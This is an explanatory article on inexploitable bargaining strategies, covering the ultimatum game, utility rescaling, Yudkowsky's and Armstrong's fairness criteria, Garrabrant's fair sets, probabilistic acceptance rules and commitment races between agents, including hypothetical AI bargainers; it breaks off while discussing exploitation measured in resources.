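# Inexploitable bargaining strategies, and how to measure exploitation when opponents have different utility functions

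## Background: bargaining games, utility functions and fair division

In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how to share the gain. Suppose two business partners, Ana and Ben, have earned $100 from a joint project, and neither can collect the money without the other's signature. Each believes they did more of the work, so Ana thinks a fair division gives her $60 and Ben $40, and Ben thinks the reverse. If both insist on their own division, neither gets paid. If Ana gives way whenever a partner insists, she gets a deal, but every future partner then has a reason to insist on a larger share.

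Research on inexploitable bargaining deals with this predicament. Roughly, a strategy is exploitable when an opponent does better by insisting on a deal that the strategy's user considers unfair than by accepting one the user considers fair. Researchers study when a willingness to compromise makes a strategy exploitable, and how to measure the opponent's gain. Ben's gain from taking a hard line could be measured in dollars or by the value he places on those dollars. These two measures can give different results once Ana has to plan for many possible Bens who want different things.

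The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two individuals who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", which gives them something to bargain over. His examples included trade between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union.

### The ultimatum game

Most of the literature studies a very small bargaining problem, the ultimatum game. One player (the proposer) suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares, and if not, both get nothing. There is no counteroffer or second round. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that the German economist Werner Güth began preparing the first experiment on the game in 1977, with 1,000 German marks of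 funding.

The game is artificial, but it resembles any deal in which neither side can trade with anyone else. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a town with only one used car for sale and only one buyer. The seller values the car at $5,000 and the buyer values it at $8,000, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that value, equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the laboratory.

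A responder who cares only about money and judges each offer when it arrives will accept $1, because one dollar is more than nothing. A proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. The responder makes no mistake at any step but still gets only $1, because being willing to accept any positive offer made the low offer attractive to the proposer.

Predicting a minimal offer requires more than Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. As Güth and Kocher point out, every division of the sum can arise in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the responder accepts $7 or more out of $10 and rejects anything less. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly $7, since a lower offer earns nothing and a higher one gives money away. The responder cannot do better than accept. The same reasoning works for a threshold of $2 or $5. To predict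 only a minimal offer, theorists also require subgame perfection, which means that the responder must react to every possible offer, including offers that are never made, in the most profitable way. This rules out the $7 threshold, because a responder who was offered $6 would earn more by accepting it than by rejecting it.

The dispute is therefore about whether a threat to refuse can be credible. Once a low offer has been made, rejecting it only costs the responder money. Being willing to refuse helps the responder only if the proposer expects it before making the offer. Suppose a proposer with $10 to split is choosing between offering $5, which the responder will surely accept, and offering $1, which the responder will reject with probability r. The low offer brings the proposer 9 × (1 − r) dollars on average, which is less than $5 only if r is greater than 4/9, or about 44 percent. A proposer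 who thinks r is zero will offer $1. If the responder then rejects it, both get nothing, and the rejection comes too late to deter the low offer.

The expectation can arise because the responder has a reputation or has made a binding promise. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes the idea behind such promises, that a bargainer can gain power over an adversary by giving up some freedom of choice. Yudkowsky considers players who can predict each other's reasoning, for example by running a copy of the other's program. The responder's policy then influences which offer the proposer makes, as well as whether it is accepted, so a policy of refusing low offers can benefit the responder. Among people the threat is credible, since many of them do turn down low offers.

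The same reasoning supports unfair demands as well as fair ones. If the proposer expects the responder to reject everything below $9, the responder can collect $9. Yudkowsky notes that if both players try to bind themselves first, neither has an obvious advantage, and no formal theory had settled who should give way. A responder who wants to resist low offers without extorting the proposer needs a standard for deciding which offers to reject, and the payoffs do not provide one.

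### Utility functions and their scales

So far the players have cared only about dollars. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe agents who care about other things, or who care about dollars in different ways. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

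The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

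Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 20 changes the utilities of the three outcomes to 35, 20 and 50. Taking the umbrella now gives 35 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32, so the walker still takes it. The same holds for any positive multiplier, any added constant and any set of options, because the expected utilities are converted in the same way as the utilities. Both lists of numbers therefore describe the same preferences. Nash stated the general rule that if u is a utility function for a person, so is au + b, provided that a is positive.

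Other changes to the numbers can reverse the advice, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the advice is now to leave it. Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* gives the example of a person for whom milk has utility 4, coffee 8 and tea 10. This person doesn't necessarily like coffee twice as much as milk, since adding 100 to each number would change that ratio. But the step from coffee to tea is half as large as the step from milk to coffee under any permitted rescaling.

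All these comparisons are within one person. Between two people the freedom to rescale causes real trouble, and it is easiest to see in the case of Ana and Ben. Let both of them care only about their own money and value each extra dollar as much as the last. One may then use the number of dollars Ana receives as her utility, and likewise for Ben. But 4 times Ben's dollars, or a quarter of them, would describe Ben's preferences equally well. Suppose an arbitrator, with $100 to divide, decides to give the two partners "equal utility":

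| Utility of y dollars to Ben | Division at which Ana's and Ben's numbers are equal |
|---|---|
| y | Ana $50, Ben $50 |
| 4y | Ana $80, Ben $20 |
| y/4 | Ana $20, Ben $80 |
| y + 40 | Ana $70, Ben $30 |

Ben would make the same choices in every row. Only the scale of his utility function differs, but that moves $60 from one partner to the other. Maximizing the pair's total utility has the same problem. With 4y for Ben, the total is highest when Ben gets all the money, and with y/4 it is highest when Ana does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can assume that a utility of 10 for Alice equals a utility of 10 for Bob. Some philosophers think that other evidence, such as evidence about happiness or need, can support comparisons between people, but the preferences that define a utility function cannot do so alone.

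### Money and the utility of money

Dollars avoid this problem because fifty dollars is the same amount whether Ana or Ben has it, and a bystander can count it without knowing anything about either of them. In this respect money is a resource, meaning something that people can count and hand over, and whose quantity does not depend on how much anyone values it.

Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a Latin paper of 1738, distinguishes the price of a thing, which is the same for everyone, from its utility, which depends on the circumstances of the person making the estimate. Bernoulli's example is a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal chances, and so pays 10,000 on average. A very poor man who owns the ticket may be wise to sell it for 9,000, while a rich man may be foolish not to buy it at that price.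 The ticket offers both men the same amounts of money at the same odds, so the right choice must differ because the money has different utility for each of them.

A simple way to model the poor man is to let the utility of money be the square root of the amount. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested this in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes. In Cramer's example, 40 million ducats give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. Suppose a bargainer with this utility function can settle for $30, or can hold out for an even chance of $100 or nothing. Holding out has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. Settling has a utility of √30, or about 5.48, so this bargainer settles. They would settle for anything above $25, because √25 = 5. A bargainer whose utility is the number of dollars would hold out, because holding out has an expected utility of 50 and settling has a utility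 of 30.

Economists call the first bargainer risk-averse, meaning that the bargainer prefers a certain sum to a gamble that pays the same sum on average. Both bargainers prefer more money to less, so they rank any two certain amounts the same way. They differ in how much utility each additional dollar adds. For the square-root bargainer, the first $25 adds 5 units of utility, while the step from $75 to $100 adds only about 1.3. One utility function cannot be turned into the other by multiplying it by a constant and adding another, so the bargainers have different preferences over gambles.

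How far money and utility diverge depends on the stakes. If the square root applies to total wealth, and the bargainer already owns $10,000, the same gamble is worth about $49.94, hardly less than its average payment of $50. Nash therefore allowed money to stand in for utility when utility is roughly proportional to money over the amounts in question. The distinction may not matter much for small sums between comfortable people, but it does for large sums or for people close to some threshold. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom, and who may therefore value that sum more than a poorer man would, so wealth alone is an unreliable guide to how much someone values money.

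A utility function also does not have to concern one's own money. A person may prefer giving to charity over dining well, or may dislike unequal divisions so strongly that they would rather both players get nothing than receive $1 while the other player gets $9. A responder who dislikes inequality this much maximizes utility by rejecting the $1, even though doing so lowers their material payoff (the money they take home).

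### Disagreement, Pareto optimality and fair points

The disagreement point is what each side gets if talks fail. In the ultimatum game, both players get nothing. In the used-car example, the seller keeps a car worth $5,000 to him and the buyer keeps her money. Neither side has reason to accept less than this, so the disagreement point sets the outer limits of a deal. Nash assigned it a utility of zero for both parties. This removes the freedom to add a constant, which rules out the last row of the table above, but each person's utilities can still be multiplied by any positive number. Equal gains in utility over the disagreement point are therefore still undefined, just as equal utilities were.

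An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes one side better off without making the other worse off. If Ana and Ben each take $40 and let $20 go to waste, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal, because $50 each would be better for both. Pareto-optimality depends only on what each person prefers, so rescaling their utilities does not affect it. But it can depend on their attitudes to risk. Suppose each bargainer's utility is the square root of the dollars they receive. Tossing a coin for the whole $100 gives each an expected utility of 5, whereas $50 each gives them about 7.1, so both prefer the split. Two bargainers who care only about the average number of dollars they receive would value the two options equally.

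Pareto optimality rules out waste but hardly constrains how the gains are divided. If Ana and Ben divide the $100 in whole dollars without wasting any, there are 101 possible divisions, and all of them are Pareto-optimal because moving from one to another always takes money from somebody. A bargainer who will accept any Pareto-optimal outcome that beats disagreement is in the same position as the responder who accepts $1. Yudkowsky argues in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that opponents who can foresee such a policy will propose only the Pareto-optimal deals that give them nearly all of the gains.

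Nash's bargaining solution selects the outcome with the largest product of the two utility gains. Symmetry is one of the conditions behind it, so it gives both sides equal gains when the situation is symmetric. But people often take into account facts that the payoffs leave out, and may not favor an equal split. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* retells a story about two friends on a Greek island. One finds $100 on the ground, and only the other has the passport needed to change it into euros. They need each other equally and may have identical utility functions, yet both could well agree that the finder deserves more than half. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, a 2018 essay, argues more generally that people use their notions of fairness to choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes.

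Agents have different notions of fairness. An agent's fair point is the division that agent considers fair, for whatever reason, such as effort, need, custom, or a theorem. It need not be objectively fair, and nobody else need endorse it. Ana's fair point is $60 for herself and $40 for Ben, while Ben's is $40 for Ana and $60 for himself. Both can be sincere, although their claims add up to $120. Yudkowsky grants that there is no standard way to split utilities evenly. He assumes that each agent starts with a fair point and asks how it should treat an opponent who has a different one.

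## Definitions of an inexploitable bargaining strategy

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

Exploitability has an exact meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý et al., 2020) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the expected utility a fully rational opponent can get against it, minus the value of the game. The value is what the opponent would get on average if both sides played optimally.

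Rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round has a value of zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, gaining an average of 25 cents a round. No other reply does better, so the strategy's exploitability is 25 cents a round. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

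The same subtraction does not work in bargaining, because there is no single value to subtract. In a zero-sum game every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected utility, whereas in the ultimatum game any division of the money can be an equilibrium. If a responder accepts $3 or more out of $10, a proposer who knows this keeps $7. That is $2 more than the proposer gets in the equilibrium with an equal split, and $2 less than in the equilibrium with a $1 offer. How exploitable the responder is therefore depends on the choice of baseline. For games that are not zero-sum, Milec and colleagues just record how much utility a strategy earns against particular opponents.

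A player of a zero-sum game can guarantee the value of the game against any opponent, but a bargainer can guarantee only the disagreement point, because the other side can always refuse a deal. A refusal hurts both sides, so lowering the opponent's payoff no longer means raising one's own. A definition of inexploitability for bargaining therefore has to account for both payoffs.

### Yudkowsky's criterion

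*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the agent's own fair point as the baseline. An agent should do worse than at its fair point only if its opponent also does worse than at that point. If negotiations fail, the agent should do worse than in the Nash equilibrium only if the opponent does too. This second condition rules out paying a blackmailer, because payment would leave the victim below the equilibrium and the blackmailer above it.

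Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round two players, here Ana and Ben, choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The players know each other's programs and can therefore make binding agreements. Cooperating throughout gives them (12, 12), with Ana's total first. Defecting throughout is the Nash equilibrium and gives them (8, 8).

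Suppose Ana considers (12, 12) fair, but finds that Ben will cooperate in only three of the four rounds, and only if she cooperates in all four. The payoffs would then be (9, 14). Ana would get 9 instead of the 8 she gets from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks she should obviously refuse. Accepting would invite the same offer from every opponent who can read her program. The criterion leads to the same answer, because Ana would get less than 12 while Ben got more.

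Ben might not be trying to cheat her. He may sincerely think that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) favors Ana. If she gives in to (11, 13), she still rewards opponents for having convenient beliefs about fairness. But she can safely agree to (10, 11). Ben then gets 11, which is less than the 12 he would have had by accepting her fair point, so his insistence has cost him a point. Ben can agree as well, since by his own standard both sides have fallen short of (11, 13). And both prefer (10, 11) to (8, 8). (The figures are only illustrative. In this game Ben can get at most 12⅔ when Ana gets 11.)

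The criterion compares what Ana and Ben each get with what that same person would get at the fair point. It never compares Ana's points with Ben's, so rescaling either utility function doesn't affect it.

The drawback is waste, because (10, 11) is not Pareto-optimal. According to Yudkowsky, the proposal responded to mathematician Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal without rewarding agents who misreport their utility functions. Yudkowsky wanted to stay as close to Pareto optimality as stable incentives allow.

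In practice, an agent prepares a descending series of bargains that starts at its fair point. Each later bargain is worse for both sides and more lopsided against the agent, for example (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The opponent also prepares a series, and the two should meet unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness. An agent may end its series well before the disagreement point if the terms become too lopsided.

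Yudkowsky adds that the opponent must be worse off even after accounting for its other opportunities. For example, a buyer who haggles for an unfairly low price and gets only half as many paperclips is no worse off if the shop next door will sell it the other half at the same price.

### How much an unfair demand should cost

Any loss to the opponent, however small, satisfies the criterion. Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky with a rule that reduces the loss to zero by giving each side what the other considers fair for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana would get 11, the amount Ben thinks she deserves, and Ben would get 12, the amount Ana thinks he deserves. Both would do better than at (10, 11). In the earlier $100 example, where each claims $60, each would get $40 and $20 would go to waste.

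Under Armstrong's rule, Ana's opinion affects only Ben's share, so she cannot gain by exaggerating her claim. Armstrong argued that if neither side may receive more than the other thinks it deserves, no other outcome could be better for both.

But Ana cannot lose by exaggerating either. If she claims $70 instead of $60, Ben's share drops to $30 and she still gets $40. One commenter asked about "pirates", opponents who maximize their own payoff but, when two outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side. Such an opponent is rational by the usual standards, and Armstrong's rule gives it no reason not to exaggerate. The same is true of an opponent that places a tiny value on harming the other side. Another commenter noticed that a player could use the fair point as a threat, because cutting the other side's share doesn't reduce the player's own.

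A third commenter generalized both proposals. Let f(x) be the most Ana will let Ben have when she gets x. The function runs from her fair point down to the disagreement point. If f is increasing, any demand that lowers Ana's payoff also lowers the maximum Ben can get, so he can't gain by demanding more than he would get at her fair point. Ben has a function of the same kind, and they settle on the best outcome that both functions allow. Yudkowsky's series is a list of points on an increasing function, and Armstrong's rule is a flat function.

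The simplest increasing function is a straight line. Suppose that for every dollar Ana falls short of her fair share, she requires Ben to fall s dollars short of the share she considers fair for him. If her fair point is $60 for herself and $40 for him, then f(x) = 40 − s(60 − x). If Ben does the same, each gets (40 − 60s)/(1 − s) dollars. The last column shows what happens if Ana raises her claim to $70 and Ben keeps his the same.

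| Loss required for each dollar conceded (s) | Both claim $60 | Ana claims $70, Ben claims $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $20 each | Ana $10, Ben $0 |
| $0.10 | $37.78 each | Ana $36.67, Ben $26.67 |
| $0 (Armstrong's rule) | $40 each | Ana $40, Ben $30 |

The series (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98) corresponds to the top row. It makes exaggeration expensive for Ana, but it also wastes $60 of the $100 when both sides are honest. At 10 cents, honest disagreement wastes about $24, and exaggerating costs Ana only $1.11 while costing Ben $11.11.

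Each side does better with a flatter function when its opponent is honest. The commenter who proposed the functions concluded that two agents that resist exploitation would approach Armstrong's rule but stop just short of it. The commenter who had raised the problem of pirates agreed that the penalty could shrink toward zero between highly intelligent agents with full access to each other's decision procedures, and called punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation. A larger penalty makes sense when there is less trust or communication is noisier.

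Yudkowsky himself answered that the right slope depends on the population. If a few agents will accept an exploitative deal, others may be tempted to demand that deal from everyone, and the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the chance of meeting an agent who accepts. So to work out how much to punish unfair demands, an agent needs to know whom else its opponents expect to meet, as well as its own fair point.

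### Fair sets

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant generalized the idea in 2017, in *Cooperative Oracles*. His definition covers any number of players, each with a finite set of actions. An outcome specifies the probability that each player chooses each of their actions. Each player has a fair set of outcomes, those in which that player does not feel exploited.

Garrabrant requires, roughly, that whatever the other players do, a player has some response that keeps the outcome inside her fair set. Ana's fair set cannot contain only outcomes in which Ben hands over $60, because none of her actions can make him do it.

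Formally, there must be a map that takes any outcome and returns a set of acceptable responses, where a response is a choice of probabilities for Ana's own actions. Her fair set consists of exactly those outcomes in which her actual response is acceptable. The map must be a Kakutani map. This means that the set it returns is never empty, that the set is convex, so any mixture of two acceptable responses is acceptable, and that the map has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of outcomes, each paired with an acceptable response, converges to a limit, the limiting response is acceptable at the limiting outcome.

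These conditions guarantee that the players' fair sets overlap. One can combine the individual maps into a single map that takes an outcome and returns every outcome in which each player responds acceptably to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that this combined map has a fixed point, an outcome that belongs to the set the map returns for it. At a fixed point, every player is responding acceptably, so the outcome lies in every fair set.

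The players then choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. Such an outcome always exists. The players can find one by maximizing one player's utility over the overlap, then maximizing the next player's utility among the outcomes that tie for that maximum, and so on for each remaining player.

Garrabrant applies this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players choose how often to cooperate. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 unit of utility and gives the other player 2. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. Now suppose each player claims the right to cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. A player who got this would receive 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the other would receive 1.8 − 1 = 0.8.

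As in the table above, each player attaches a penalty to disagreement. Each limits the opponent's utility to 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which their own utility falls short of 1.1. A player who gets u therefore limits the opponent to 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), or 0.69 + 0.1u. Both players reach their limits with the same utility when u = 0.69 + 0.1u, so each gets about 0.767. When both cooperate equally often, their utility equals their rate of cooperation, so each cooperates about 77 percent of the time. They lose almost a quarter of the gains because each wanted to cooperate ten percentage points less than the other.

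The theorem does not ensure that the result looks fair to an outsider. Garrabrant notes that agents may find it perfectly fair to exploit others. In another example, one player always cooperates and is content with any outcome in which it cooperates, while the other objects only to getting less than its opponent. Both players therefore accept every outcome in which the first cooperates, including those in which the second always defects. All of these outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and the definition does not determine the choice among them.

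Garrabrant also had in mind agents with access to everyone's actions through something like a reflective oracle, an idealized device that lets programs reason about one another without looping forever. An overlap between fair sets helps less when bargainers have to guess each other's sets.

### Accepting unfair offers with some probability

A responder in the ultimatum game cannot propose a compromise that is worse for both sides. But by choosing the probability with which she accepts, she can give the proposer any expected payoff between what he gets if she accepts and what he gets if she refuses.

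An early version of this idea appeared in the replies to Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal. An agent that considers (12, 12) fair can agree to (11, 13) with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise defect throughout. The opponent's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal, while the agent expects 10.4. The opponent is therefore indifferent between the two deals, which is also the weakness of Armstrong's rule. A slightly lower probability makes the opponent prefer the fair deal.

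The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let F be the opponent's utility at the agent's fair point, K its utility if the agent gives in to the demand, and D its utility if there is no agreement. If the agent gives in with probability p, the opponent expects pK + (1 − p)D. This is less than F whenever

p < (F − D)/(K − D).

In the ultimatum game D is zero, so the limit is F/K. Suppose there are 12 coins, the responder considers an even split fair, and the proposer offers her 5 and keeps 7. She should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, or about 86 percent. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 coins, and she expects about 4.3, whereas refusing would get her nothing. If he keeps 8, her acceptance probability should be a little further below the limit of 6/8, so that he earns less on average from the greedier offer. Yudkowsky described this rule in a work of fiction, and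 *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for $10. In an earlier version by Yudkowsky, the responder accepts $4 out of $10 with a probability of 83 percent, which leaves the proposer with $4.98 on average and the responder with $3.32.

A responder who refuses anything below $5 is also inexploitable, since unfair offers bring the proposer nothing. But she gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair. Under the probabilistic rule, she would accept that offer about 99.8 percent of the time.

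The formula also applies to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get 0, and if neither does, they crash and get −100 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 2 on average, and a driver might reasonably consider this fair. If the opponent instead commits to driving straight, then F = 2, K = 5 and D = −100, so the limit is 102/105, or about 97.1 percent.

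If a driver swerves 97 percent of the time, an opponent who threatens to go straight nearly always succeeds, but gets an expected payoff of 1.85, less than the coin would have given. The driver's own expected payoff is −3.97, which is far better than the −100 of never giving way but worse than the −1 of always giving way. However, 3 percent of such confrontations end in a crash, and few people would consider that a small risk when the disaster is a war.

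To apply the formula, the agent has to know the opponent's utility function. Multiplying that function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the limit, because both cancel out, but a different attitude to risk does. An agent that knows nothing about what the opponent stands to gain or lose can be sure of not rewarding a threat only if it never gives in.

D also has to account for whatever the opponent can do after a refusal. Suppose a proposer dividing $10 opens by asking for $9 and can fall back on an equal split if the responder refuses. If she accepts the opening offer 55 percent of the time, he expects 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = $7.20. D is $5, the same as F, so the limit falls to zero and she has to refuse every unfair opening offer. She could instead refuse to consider later offers, but she would lose honest deals with people who come back because they have learned something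 new.

The proposer may also not know which type of responder he faces. Yudkowsky considers a responder who accepts $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70 percent, so the proposer expects to earn $4.90. Other responders, called "doves", accept the same offer 90 percent of the time, which raises the expected amount to $6.30. If more than one in fourteen responders are doves, the proposer earns more on average by offering everyone $3 than by offering everyone $5.

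Gentler rules are even more sensitive to doves. If responders accept $4 with a probability of 83 percent and doves always accept it, a proposer who cannot tell them apart does better by offering $4 once 2 percent of the population are doves. If the other responders always refused $4, doves would have to make up more than five sixths of the population for that offer to be better. Accepting most unfair offers reduces the losses from honest disagreement, but it deters exploitation only if opponents can recognize the responder or doves are rare.

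In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a risk analyst at a financial company describes trying the method on their boss. Before their performance review, they announced that they would certainly stay at the company if they got the top rating, and would stay with probabilities of 90, 70 and 50 percent for successively worse ratings. They got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll, and the company had thought the analyst's offer of a way to verify the randomness unnecessary. A less trusting counterpart might have suspected that the analyst would stay whatever the die showed. One commenter warned that in most workplaces the announcement would permanently damage trust.

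### Where the fair point comes from

All of these definitions take the fair point as given, so an agent can be both inexploitable and grossly unfair. For example, a responder might consider $9 out of $10 her fair share and accept an offer of $5 so rarely that the proposer expects less than $1 from making it. She meets the criterion just as well as a responder who wants an equal split.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder should not take advantage of this by announcing a greedier schedule. For example, she might accept each offer with a probability equal to the square of her share. This particular schedule backfires, because the proposer's best reply is to offer her two thirds of the money, which she accepts with a probability of 4/9, so she expects about $2.96 out of $10. Against a proposer who makes the most profitable offer, she would do better with the flat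 $9 threshold described earlier.

The proposer can protect himself with a fair point of his own. If he considers $5 each fair, he can offer her $9 at most 55 percent of the time and otherwise make an offer she will refuse. Her expected payoff is then at most $4.95, slightly less than if she had asked for $5. A greedy standard therefore earns her more against proposers who give in, but less against those who use the criterion.

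This gives everyone a reason to adopt the standard that others already hold, much as drivers have a reason to drive on the side of the road that others use. It does not single out a particular standard. If everybody in a population thought responders deserved $9, a proposer who held out for $5 would lose money.

### Opponents who commit first

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyzes a proposer who can either moderate his proposals or cherry-pick the policies that suit him, and a responder who sometimes has to answer uninformed. If she would otherwise sometimes accept and sometimes refuse, she gains by committing in advance to refuse more often, because he then moderates more often. In some examples he gains too, because the commitment reduces his temptation to cherry-pick. For large packages of policies, the commitment can greatly increase her payoff, which is close to zero without it.

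But the proposer may also be able to commit. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who responds to the responder's schedule by saying that he committed to offering a fifth of the money before he heard of her. Her schedule can no longer change his offer. If she follows it, she accepts $2 out of $10 with a probability just below 5/8, so she expects about $1.25, when she could have had $2 by accepting outright.

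Yudkowsky thinks she should still follow the schedule against an inflexible opponent, as long as somebody designed that opponent. If she made an exception for simple programs that cannot change their behavior, agents able to modify themselves would turn into such programs before meeting her. A farmer with an unproductive field, however, gains nothing by refusing a poor harvest, because nobody made the field yield little grain in order to influence the farmer.

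The distinction makes sense, but it can be hard to apply because the responder has to work out why her opponent is inflexible, and a clever opponent will try to make the inflexibility look like a constraint outside anyone's control. A company does something similar when it has customers negotiate with employees who have no authority to change the terms.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the objection further in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). The advice under discussion is to commit to a fair demand and to refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that this would solve the problem only if nearly all capable agents followed the advice, or if opponents chose their policies in response to it. Capable agents may not converge on one way of making such decisions, especially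 if they feel pressure to commit before they can communicate. A bargainer who follows the advice deliberately doesn't adjust to opponents, to avoid being exploitable, but an opponent can refuse to adjust for the same reason and demand more.

One commenter replied that an agent might simulate its opponent and see that a high demand would fail, or might have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni answered that an agent seeing its opponent's commitment to a high demand has just as much reason to give in. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be uncommon, because fair demands are acceptable to more agents, and thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but objects to treating the problem as solved.

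Yudkowsky's descending series has a related problem, because an opponent may prefer not to take part. In DiGiovanni's example, a friendly AI system bargains with a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that the friendly system would back down rather than fight. It also expects that if both agree to use the series, the friendly system will no longer fear conflict and will start with a higher demand, so Clippy opts out. The friendly system could promise to demand no more than it would have without the series, but Clippy would have to verify what that demand would have been.

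*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes a procedure in which agents keep their original demands but agree to fall back on a less destructive outcome if the demands clash. It gives conditions under which each side prefers to take part. Each agent is then sure of at least as much as it would get from its least preferred Pareto-optimal outcome. The formal paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), also proves that this kind of renegotiation cannot guarantee more.

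The guarantee is more valuable when disagreement is worse. It doesn't help Ana and Ben, because the Pareto-optimal division that Ana likes least gives her $0, the same as a failed negotiation. In Chicken, it ensures each driver an expected payoff of at least −1, compared with −100 for a crash. The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. Macé and colleagues require that agents choose their commitments independently, that everyone can verify the commitments, and that nobody expects opponents to bargain harder against those who take part.

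Work published in 2026 has focused on the timing of commitments. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment. They could add an escape clause promising to back down if they discover an incompatible demand. But an opponent who knew of the clause would have a reason to make such a demand, so each may prefer to commit without the clause.

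The agenda looks for ways to make disagreement less harmful, rather than trying to make the two sides agree on a fair division. For example, both sides could accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument may hold even when agents do not commit simultaneously, but that this needs checking. One of the 2024 algorithms also needs fixing, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which lets opponents exploit it.

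DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lets agents choose when to commit and whether to find out what the other side has committed to. An agent that cannot yet make the commitment it wants may choose not to learn about its opponent's commitments, so that the opponent has nothing to gain by committing early. If the opponent does the same, both may lock in demands that add up to more than the whole resource. DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that bargainers reach a Nash equilibrium. Two agents in this position can both satisfy Yudkowsky's criterion and still end up with nothing.

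## The argument that exploitation must be counted in resources

The definitions so far compare what an opponent gets by insisting with what the same opponent would get at a fair point. A harder comparison, between agents with different utility functions, came up in the comments on *Conceptual problems with utility functions*. A reader remarked that agents who value fairness do better in some games than agents who follow the usual theory. The essay's author asked what "better" could mean when the two agents want different things. The reader thought the comparison still made sense for agents whose utility functions differ by one or two small tweaks, but admitted it might be hard to formalize. The author replied that valuing fairness changes how an agent acts, so the difference may be too large to ignore.

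One possible answer, from the author's follow-up of 21 July 2018, is to compare such agents by the resources they take.

### The 60/40 example

The follow-up describes two partners in the position of Ana and Ben, who each claim 60 percent of a joint profit. The author suggests that both should randomize, so that each gets 40 percent on average and a fifth of negotiations fail. With $100 at stake, they could use Ana's division 40 percent of the time and Ben's 40 percent of the time, and get nothing the other 20 percent. Each would then average 0.4 × $60 + 0.4 × $40 = $40.

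Armstrong's rule, which gives each side what the other considers fair for it, leads to the same averages. The author likes the result because both partners get some money and neither can get more by having a more biased notion of fairness.

Ana is using two notions of fairness. One leads her to claim $60. The other, which the author calls "meta-fairness" or inexploitability, leads her to prefer both of them getting $40 over her getting $40 and Ben getting $60. She gets $40 either way, so she is choosing to destroy $20 that Ben could have had.

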